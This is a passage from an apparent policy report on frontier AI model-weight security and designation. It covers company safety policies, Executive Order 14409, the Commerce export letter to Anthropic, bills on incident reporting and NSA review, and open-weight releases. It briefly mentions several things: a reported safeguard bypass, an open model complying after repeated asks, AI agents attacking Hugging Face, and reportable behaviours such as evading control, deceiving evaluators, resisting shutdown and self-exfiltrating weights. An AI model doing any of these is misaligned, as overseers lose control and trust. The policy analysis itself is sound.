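Under these policies, each company judges its own models, and its costs depend on the result. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. An internal advisory group reviews the test results, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgement on the risks. Anthropic must seek outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information.

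Developers face extra costs when they find that a model is dangerous. OpenAI says its stricter research security brought great cost and delay, and that its new monitoring of the models' behaviour uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A legal duty triggered by such a finding would add to those costs, which is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan reject capability triggers for now.

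Opus 4 and Astra are evidence against the most cynical view, since both companies accepted costs before they were sure they had to. But these decisions were voluntary, the companies could limit or reverse them, and both could expect credit for caution. Outsiders see announcements that a model has reached a threshold, but rarely the borderline cases in which a company decides that one has not.

The developer can also change the rule. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, a rewrite and four updates, and three of the updates revised the definition of a threshold. Some changes made the definitions clearer, but a company that can redefine a threshold can also set it too high for its models to reach. On May 14, 2025, in the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It argued that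 the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but RAND places insiders at SL3, and a regulator might have disagreed.

Rivals' behaviour can also weaken these promises. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

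### What a law would have to fix first

California requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could make a voluntary trigger enforceable. But the companies decide what goes into those frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that applies the relevant parts of its own policy to legal requirements, and Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy.

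A legislature that wanted its own capability trigger would first have to choose the risk domains, because the companies disagree even about whether hacking should count. It would then need thresholds that a tester can apply. OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two honest testers could disagree about how many systems that means. A regulator could instead specify a set of test systems, keep it secret so that developers cannot train on it, and replace it regularly.

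The statute would also have to state what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Opus 4 and, at first, Astra. If the duty begins only when someone proves that a model is dangerous, it begins too late to prevent theft. If uncertainty is enough to trigger the duty, the developer needs a way to clear its model, and the law needs a deadline for the decision. Each threshold would need a security level that specifies which attackers it must stop. That level should be written before any model reaches the threshold, so that the standard isn't still being worked out when the weights are already on a server.

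The law would also have to settle who runs the tests. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses, without creating unnecessary work for smaller companies. Those third parties would need access to a version of the model without refusals, which would create another place where someone could steal it. Testers would therefore have to meet the same security standard as the developer or work inside the developer's systems.

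## Executive Order 14409 and the Commerce letter to Anthropic: capability tests run by government

Under the companies' own policies, developers test their models and decide what the results mean. In June 2026 the Trump administration took over part of that judgement. The president ordered security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, and ten days later, without waiting for the test, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models. Neither action required a company to secure its model weights, but both show how a government might identify dangerous models without relying on compute or revenue.

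### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides that level after consulting the head of CISA and White House advisers on cyber policy and technology.

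The order does not define the term, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It gives no figure for compute, revenue or spending, so a model of any size could qualify. The agencies had 60 days, until August 1 by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

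By the same date the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

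The 30 days are counted back from the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected customers on May 1 and to everyone on July 1, the government's access would start around April 1.

Under a closing clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers may still find the framework hard to ignore. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises them to prepare for the benchmark and consider adding the 30 days to their release schedules. It also thinks the framework could become the foundation for stronger federal oversight. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray also interprets the voluntary framework as having mandatory implications.

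The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot see the tasks or how the agencies score them. The order does not specify whether the threshold must also be secret, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the threshold or a list of covered models. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can choose how much a company learns about its own result.

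One aim of Trump's order is to protect American intellectual property from theft. But its section on frontier models requires safeguards against hackers and insiders only for the access that developers give the government. When the NSA decides that a model is covered, the order adds no protection for the developer's own copy of the weights, which exists before the government's access begins and lasts longer.

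### The Commerce letter of June 12

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which had recently released its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

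*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. At first the public knew of the directive only through Anthropic, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to rely on the company's description, which said the directive cited "national security authorities". Reporters obtained copies of the letter a few days later.

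Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mills, writing in September for a small news site, attributes them to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which could have given users hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to withhold.

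Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for named organisations, after concluding that suitable safeguards were in place for them. Mills puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

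Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day and continued to widen access to Mythos 5 through the Glasswing programme.

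### Coverage by letter

The clause against licensing did not stop Lutnick because it limits only what that part of the executive order authorises, and he relied on a separate body of law, the Export Administration Regulations. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the letter as an "is informed" requirement under those rules. Export controls usually apply to goods and technology on published lists, but an "is informed" letter lets Commerce tell one company that it needs a licence for something the lists do not control.

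The letter was the quickest form of designation and took effect immediately. Lutnick did not need to know how much compute Anthropic had used, and he did not wait for the NSA's benchmark, which was not due for another seven weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

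Commerce gained speed by acting without a rule that other companies could follow. A rival with an equally capable model had no threshold to compare it with, and could have gone on selling it until Commerce wrote to that company too. Mayer Brown describes uncertainty across the cloud-computing and AI industry. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent while the restriction was in force, warned Lutnick that an action against one company raised questions for the whole American AI sector.

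The European Commission designates models under published criteria and must give reasons, whereas Lutnick's letter arrived without warning and the restriction ended after private talks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any future restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Disclosure would help other developers most, since they could learn from one restriction what might lead to restrictions on their own models.

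The Commerce letter was poorly timed and partly misdirected as a protection against theft of the models' weights. It arrived after release, when the weights had existed for some time. It was reportedly prompted by a failure of the models' safeguards, which matter little once someone has stolen the weights. A licence requirement also restricts only the company's own transfers and does nothing to stop a hacker from taking the weights.

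Commerce has a firmer legal basis for controlling model weights than for controlling use. The Harvard Law Review essay treats as unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. Sending the weights themselves to another country looks much more like an ordinary export of technology. If a court ruled out control over replies, Commerce might therefore keep its power over where a company stores and sends its weights. That power would still cover only transfers, so a company that kept its weights in one poorly defended American data centre would comply.

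### A bill to designate models and report theft

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 25, while the Fable and Mythos restrictions were still in force. The bill would replace decisions about individual companies with published regulations. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate the models and developers that meet them.

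The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do, or seriously risks doing, the things that the bill makes reportable. These include:

- evading human control, deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown;
- materially helping with cyberattacks on important systems;
- accelerating AI research without being prompted to;
- helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise make.

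A covered developer would also have to report, within seven days, unauthorised access to its model weights, a successful theft, or an attempt it judges had a credible prospect of succeeding. It would have to report a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Near misses would count if only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm. A developer that fails to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would be a separate offence.

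Moran's bill would give a developer seven days to report a theft, starting when it knows or reasonably believes the theft has happened, whereas the reporting period under California's law doesn't start until someone is hurt. The government could therefore start looking for the thief before anyone used the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a faster report, but its compute threshold would exclude a small, dangerous model that Commerce could designate under Moran's bill.

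The duty to report begins only after designation, and the bill's power to demand records covers only people already subject to the bill. Commerce would therefore have to learn of an unknown developer's dangerous model from public tests, other agencies or someone who volunteers the information, much as the European Commission must. The bill also sets no date for reviewing the thresholds after the first regulations, so they could become outdated as models improve.

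Moran's bill is confusing about firms that modify models. It covers a firm that substantially modifies "a covered model" in a way that causes it to meet a threshold, but a covered model has normally met one already. The harder case is a firm that makes an uncovered model dangerous through further training. Commerce could probably treat that firm as the developer of a new model, though clearer wording would help.

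Moran's bill is not a security mandate, because it contains no duty to protect weights, and it could make one harder to enforce. To encourage frank reports, the bill would bar governments from using them to regulate the developer or bring enforcement actions against it, except to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty itself. If Congress also passed a security mandate, an inspector who learned from a report that a company had left its weights unguarded would need independent evidence to fine it. The early warning that reports provide may justify this limit, but a legislature should choose it deliberately.

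### A bill for NSA review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would have Commerce write regulations defining "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, according to MeriTalk. Developers of those models would have to give the NSA access to each model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

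The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency would have full access. To release the model, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations, which might include better protection of the weights. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

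Gottheimer's bill uses capability tests to decide whether a covered model is safe to release. The NSA would test only models that meet a separate definition, and MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5 give no threshold for it. Commerce could choose a compute threshold, and the bill would then miss a small dangerous model, as the state laws do. Because release triggers the review, a company would not have to submit a model it kept for its own use.

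| Measure | Who chooses the models | Dangers it names | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director sets the threshold | Hacking | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| Commerce letter | Commerce Secretary, one company at a time | Use by foreign military intelligence | Licence for foreign access |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce, by regulation | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Reports of theft and other incidents |
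| American AI Security Act | Commerce, by regulation | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | NSA review before release |

Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as his bill's only sponsor, and his party will be in the minority in the next Congress. Gottheimer's party will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That improves his bill's chances of a vote, but Trump's order favours voluntary testing, and 259 is short of the 290 House votes needed to override a veto.

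### Finding the small dangerous model

A capability test could correctly sort the ten hypothetical developers from the first section, which no compute threshold could do. It would identify A, B and H, whose models are dangerous, and exclude the other seven however much they had spent. But this works only if H's model is tested. Under Trump's order, H would have to volunteer its model, and under Gottheimer's bill, Commerce would first have to define covered models broadly enough to include it.

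That definition can cover only as many models as testers have time to review. Suppose one NSA team reviews one model at a time and spends 30 days on each, or about 12 models a year. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 68 new models above 10^26 FLOP a year between 2027 and 2030. Reviewing those would take almost six teams, before any extensions or repeat reviews of modified models. A definition broad enough to include H's model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would make the queue much longer.

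Private testers could do some of the testing, but Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government therefore still needs an easy way to decide which models to test first, and compute is the obvious candidate. Officials could add models that do unexpectedly well on public benchmarks, so that testing H's model would not depend on a volunteer.

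What the government tests for matters as much as which models it tests. If H's model is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon, a benchmark of hacking ability may miss this danger. The two bills also cover biology, but the NSA's main expertise is in intelligence and computer security, so it would need specialists from other agencies to judge a biological result. Such results also take longer to establish, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

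### Preparing for a secret test

Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them and attackers from learning about unrepaired software flaws. But a company that cannot see the test cannot tell how close its next model will come to the threshold. This uncertainty matters little under a voluntary framework, but it would matter a great deal if the result triggered a duty to build defences that take years.

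Chance makes the problem worse near the threshold. If a model is covered when it succeeds on at least 60% of a benchmark's 50 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% would still be covered a little more than one time in four. With 400 tasks, it would be covered only about one time in 40. An outsider who knows neither the number of tasks nor the margin cannot tell a clear result from a lucky one.

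The government could keep the test tasks secret and publish almost everything else, including the abilities it measures, the number of tasks, the threshold and a few retired examples. Developers could then build similar tests of their own. A company cannot dispute a score on tasks it is not allowed to see, so in an appeal, reviewers with security clearance could examine the tasks on its behalf, and a court could consider classified evidence in private.

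### The months before the result

A government review lengthens the time between the end of a model's training and the verdict on it. In the earlier example, training takes 66 days, and the developer's own tests take another 25. A 30-day NSA review would then end on day 121. With Gottheimer's extension it would end on day 151, when the finished weights would have existed for 85 days.

Trump's order lets developers ask about models that are still in development, which suggests a partial remedy. A security mandate could require developers to ask, and could have both government testers and the developer examine checkpoints during training.

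Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release a model if the NSA misses its review deadline, which keeps a slow agency from blocking a product indefinitely. A mandate would also need to require the developer to protect the weights until the review is finished, even if the deadline has passed and the company has started selling access. Otherwise, the agency's delay would leave a possibly dangerous model exposed.

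## Open-weight releases: exempt them, protect them until release, or control the release

A duty to protect a model's weights from theft loses its purpose once the developer publishes them, because anyone can download them. A mandate needs a rule for covered models that become open-weight, whatever test it uses to choose which models to cover.

Exempting open-weight models leaves a gap, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is no safer when its weights are public. An exemption may also encourage publication, since a developer required to meet SL4 could avoid the requirement by uploading its weights instead of spending years building defences. A company that makes its money selling access to its best model would be unlikely to do this, but one that trails the leaders and gives models away to attract users might.

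Drafters have tried exempting published weights, requiring protection until publication, and putting conditions on publication itself.

### Exempting published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, exempted open-weight models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it limited exports of AI chips, but it also created export control code 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule required companies to have a licence or an exception to send those weights abroad.

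The code did not cover published weights. Its compute threshold, initially 10^26 FLOP, also moved with the best open model, so the code would stop covering a closed model once anyone could download an equally or more powerful one. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption.

The Code of Practice compares models by capability, while the Diffusion Rule compared them by compute. If a company published the weights of a disappointing model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a compute threshold that rose to match it would exempt a rival's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the closed model were far better at hacking.

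*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the legal text archived by AGORA, applied to private weights made abroad if the developer had trained them in a data centre equipped with controlled US chips. It also covered foreign-made copies that someone had fine-tuned or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to make the file smaller), so people could not easily avoid the rule by modifying the weights.

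The rule also set security conditions for an exception that let developers send controlled weights without a licence to companies based in a listed group of countries. The recipient had to keep the weights outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for approved data centres. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the subjects of its data centre requirements, including FedRAMP High (a strict US standard for cloud services that handle government data), defences specific to AI, and the security of ownership, suppliers and staff. An inspector could check a building against requirements like these more easily than against a duty of "adequate" protection. But they applied only to copies sent abroad under the exception, so the law did not require the same protection for the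 developer's own copy in the United States.

Nobody had to meet these conditions. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the storage paragraphs. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

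The Trump administration has since made a similar distinction. Tech Brew reported that the White House's August 2026 framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release, which followed Executive Order 14409, covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The White House had not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggested that a voluntary safety review is fairly pointless for open models because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that leaving open models alone might encourage American companies to build more of them to compete with cheap Chinese ones.

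The first reason is weak. Removing a model's safeguards defeats a review of those safeguards, but the benchmark in Trump's order measures the model's capabilities, which stay the same after someone downloads it. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, because a company can switch off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't withdraw published weights. The second reason involves a real trade-off between industrial policy and security.

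### Protecting weights until release

California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act take the second approach, protecting weights until release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, and the federal bill would require them to describe how they secure "nonpublic" ones. Under both wordings the duty ends at publication, but a developer that plans to publish still has much to protect before then.

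The period before publication matters most. If training takes 66 days and the developer's tests another 25, as in the earlier example, the developer holds the finished weights for 25 days before it can sensibly decide whether to publish. If a thief copies them during that time, the developer can no longer keep the model private, even if the tests go badly.

A developer may also have versions that it never intends to publish, such as one without refusals or one trained further on hazardous tasks to find the limits of its ability. Protecting the version without refusals gains little once the ordinary version is public, since users can remove the refusals themselves. The version trained on hazardous tasks deserves more protection because it can do things that the published one cannot.

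An exemption should attach to a particular set of weights and never to a company, because the same company or model family may include stronger closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025 and released its closed model GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its index of general ability. Exempting "open-weight developers" would have excused OpenAI from protecting GPT-5.

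Tampering is a separate danger. An attacker who secretly alters a model before publication could plant a hidden flaw in a file that thousands of organisations then download and run. After publication, someone could still replace the file on the download page. The two American texts cover models only until publication, but requiring developers to publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine file would take little effort and would let users check their copies.

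"Nonpublic" is clearer than "unreleased," the word California applies to model weights. A company that sells access to a model through its website has released the model but not its weights, so "unreleased" could cause disputes over whether those weights are covered. Neither word settles whether weights shared with a limited group are covered. According to ComplexDiscovery, open-weight developers usually publish under a licence and withhold some or all of the training recipe, so even public weights can come with conditions. A statute could define weights as public only when anyone can obtain them without the developer's approval. It should also keep the penalty for a developer whose poor security let a thief publish the weights, because otherwise the breach itself would end the developer's duty to protect them.

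The FRONTIER Act adds a mild control on publication. The U.S. House text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer must then publish a new report on the model, though nobody has to approve the release. An official would write the criteria for when an assessment is necessary, so the provision's strength would depend on regulations that do not exist yet.

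### Controlling the release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part, and the bill expressly counts open-source release as deployment. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day.

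For open weights, the bill's main strength is that the developer has to join the programme while the model is still private, the only time when a test result can change what happens to it. The bill also has no general-ability requirement, so it would cover a protein model above the threshold, unlike the rules in California or the EU.

But the programme does not require models to pass its tests. The department would test for risks such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had taken part and handed over whatever the department requested could release the model the next day, even if the results were alarming. The bill also sets no time limit for testing and does not make clear whether a developer must wait for the report. To control releases, a legislature would have to give someone the power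 to forbid them, with deadlines and a right of appeal.

The bill contains no duty to protect weights either, and it could add to the risk of theft. The department may ask for the code, training data and weights of a covered system, which would give the government a second copy of each leading model. Some of the testing would be classified, which suggests secure facilities, but the bill sets no security standard for the copies.

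The bill also burdens companies that build on open models. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. If a company published a model above the threshold and 1,000 firms substantially modified it for their products, each firm would have to join the programme before selling the result.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the compute threshold is likely to be disputed because some high-risk systems might fall below it. This is already a serious problem for open models. Epoch AI's compute estimates for recent Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, range from about 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is 17 to 25 times as high. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would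 take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A later bill from Senator Blackburn's office also includes sections, with the same headings, on an obligation to participate and an advanced AI evaluation programme.

The EU AI Act puts duties on developers who publish model weights but does not require them to get permission first. Article 53 excuses developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek would therefore have the full set of duties for an open model above that threshold,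 including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity, unless it rebutted the presumption. After publication, cybersecurity can protect little beyond the unpublished versions.

The Act's recitals explain that early notification is especially valuable for models that developers plan to publish, because compliance is harder to secure after publication. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall does not reach copies on other people's computers. In an extreme case, the duty to reduce systemic risks might require a developer not to publish a model at all, although the Act does not state this explicitly.

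| Text | While the weights are private | When the developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Licence or secure storage for exports | Control ends, and may end for weaker closed models |
| White House framework, as reported | Voluntary hacking tests of closed models | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Large developers describe their protections | Security duty ends |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers secure the weights | New risk assessment may be necessary |
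| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal testing, no duty to protect weights | Illegal unless the developer takes part in testing |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity, evaluation, incident reports | Allowed, and most other duties continue |

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of guarding a closed model depends on how soon an open-weight model matches it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its estimate from October 2025, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

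The gap may be longer than four months. Over the same period the open models scored 8 points lower on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2, below GPT-5's score from nearly six months earlier.

The main evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which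 is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was not among the best at hacking.

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying the figures to other abilities. It also doesn't know whether open models will repeat the leap that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, one of the largest it has seen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its own hacking index at 6 to 7 months, using the newer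 GLM-5.3, so the narrowing AISI saw may not have lasted.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the developer in the earlier example finishes training on day 66, releases its closed model on day 91, and sees a published model match it four months later, around day 211. The finished weights are worth stealing for about 145 days. A 30-day government review before release would extend that to about 175 days. A thief who takes the weights on day 66 gains a lead of almost five months over everyone who waits for the published model. The lead shrinks to one month if the theft happens three months after release.

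That benefit seems small for one model, given that RAND thought the defences might take five years to build, but a company can use the same defences for every model. OpenAI released GPT-5 and five successors between August 2025 and April 2026, one every 52 days on average, according to Epoch AI's data. At that pace, defences that lasted five years would guard about 35 models.

A stolen model keeps a thief ahead of the public only until a published model matches it. If that takes four months, a thief who stole only GPT-5 on its release day would have lost the lead by December 2025. A thief who stole each new model on its release day would have stayed ahead throughout, because the next theft came before the previous lead ran out. In general, if published models trail by L months and a developer releases a better model every T months, a thief who takes each one is ahead for L/T of the time,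 or all of it when T is shorter than L. With one release a year, the thief is ahead for a third of the time if the lag is four months and 58% if it is seven.

The harm from a stolen model can also outlast its lead over open-weight models. An intruder who uses it to get into a hospital's network can still be there after an open-weight model has caught up. AISI describes the lag as a preparation window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools, but a thief gets those tools during the window.

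The lag exists partly because the leading developers keep their weights private. A thief who published a stolen model would eliminate it for everyone, so a mandate protects the lag as well as each model.

Some attackers value the lead more than others. An amateur who can wait four months has little reason to attempt a difficult theft, so a mandate mostly delays amateurs' access. An intelligence service that wants to break into systems before their owners repair them has no free substitute for early access. This supports aiming a mandate at state attackers, even though their operations are the most expensive to stop.

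### The arguments over open release

AISI warns about open models' risks but also describes their benefits fairly. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices.

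Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

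The case against open release is that it is permanent. AISI notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights can never again control how they are used or withdraw the model. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times.

Evidence of actual danger from open weights is more recent. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, examined their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do without them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Two years later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly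 $1,000 each.

That result weakens the claim that open models add nothing for an attacker, but it concerns only one kind of attack. It doesn't cover biological weapons, where the evidence on whether AI helps novices is thin even for closed models. A legislature could reasonably restrict the publication of only those models that pass a specific test of hacking ability. A general ban on large open models would give up the benefits of many harmless ones.

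### Publishers abroad

The strongest open models mostly come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Congress can forbid OpenAI from publishing a model, but it has little power over a company that uploads one from Beijing. On paper, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply to anyone who deploys an advanced system for use in American or foreign commerce, but a court would struggle to collect a daily fine from a firm with no assets in the country. The bill's definition of deployment covers only acts by developers, so an American website that hosts the foreign file would probably not break the law. A stricter law could cover hosting sites, but users could download the same file from a server elsewhere.

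Export controls reach further. The Diffusion Rule claimed authority over foreign weights produced with American chips, and BIS could in theory extend such a rule to publication. The rule would not apply to models trained on other chips, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to use for V5. The EU requires non-European developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the Union, even if they publish the weights. But most of the Chinese models in Epoch AI's data fall below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate them as systemic-risk models before this requirement applied.

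Controlling domestic releases therefore achieves most when a domestic developer's model is well ahead of anything already available. If an American company published a model no better than GLM-5.3, attackers would gain little new, and a ban would mainly deprive the company of users. If it published its best closed model, attackers everywhere would get those capabilities months sooner. A legislature could limit the control to models that test clearly better at a dangerous task than the best published model from any country, which would leave most open releases unrestricted.

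Foreign releases can also change which risks domestic developers must guard against. California's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, let a developer disregard information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, so the same answer from a free Chinese model doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusion, but it also defines the weapons risk as assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. Each foreign release would then narrow the risks that the developer's framework, including its protection of weights, has to address. If Congress wants that result, it should at least require a test showing that the foreign model gives the same help.

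## The same developers put through each test

Applying each test to nine developers shows where the tests agree and where they differ. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and a university computing consortium such as New York's Empire AI. SSI is a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The results are for late 2026, and many rest on estimates because developers seldom publish all the information a coverage test requires.

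### Revenue, spending and compute

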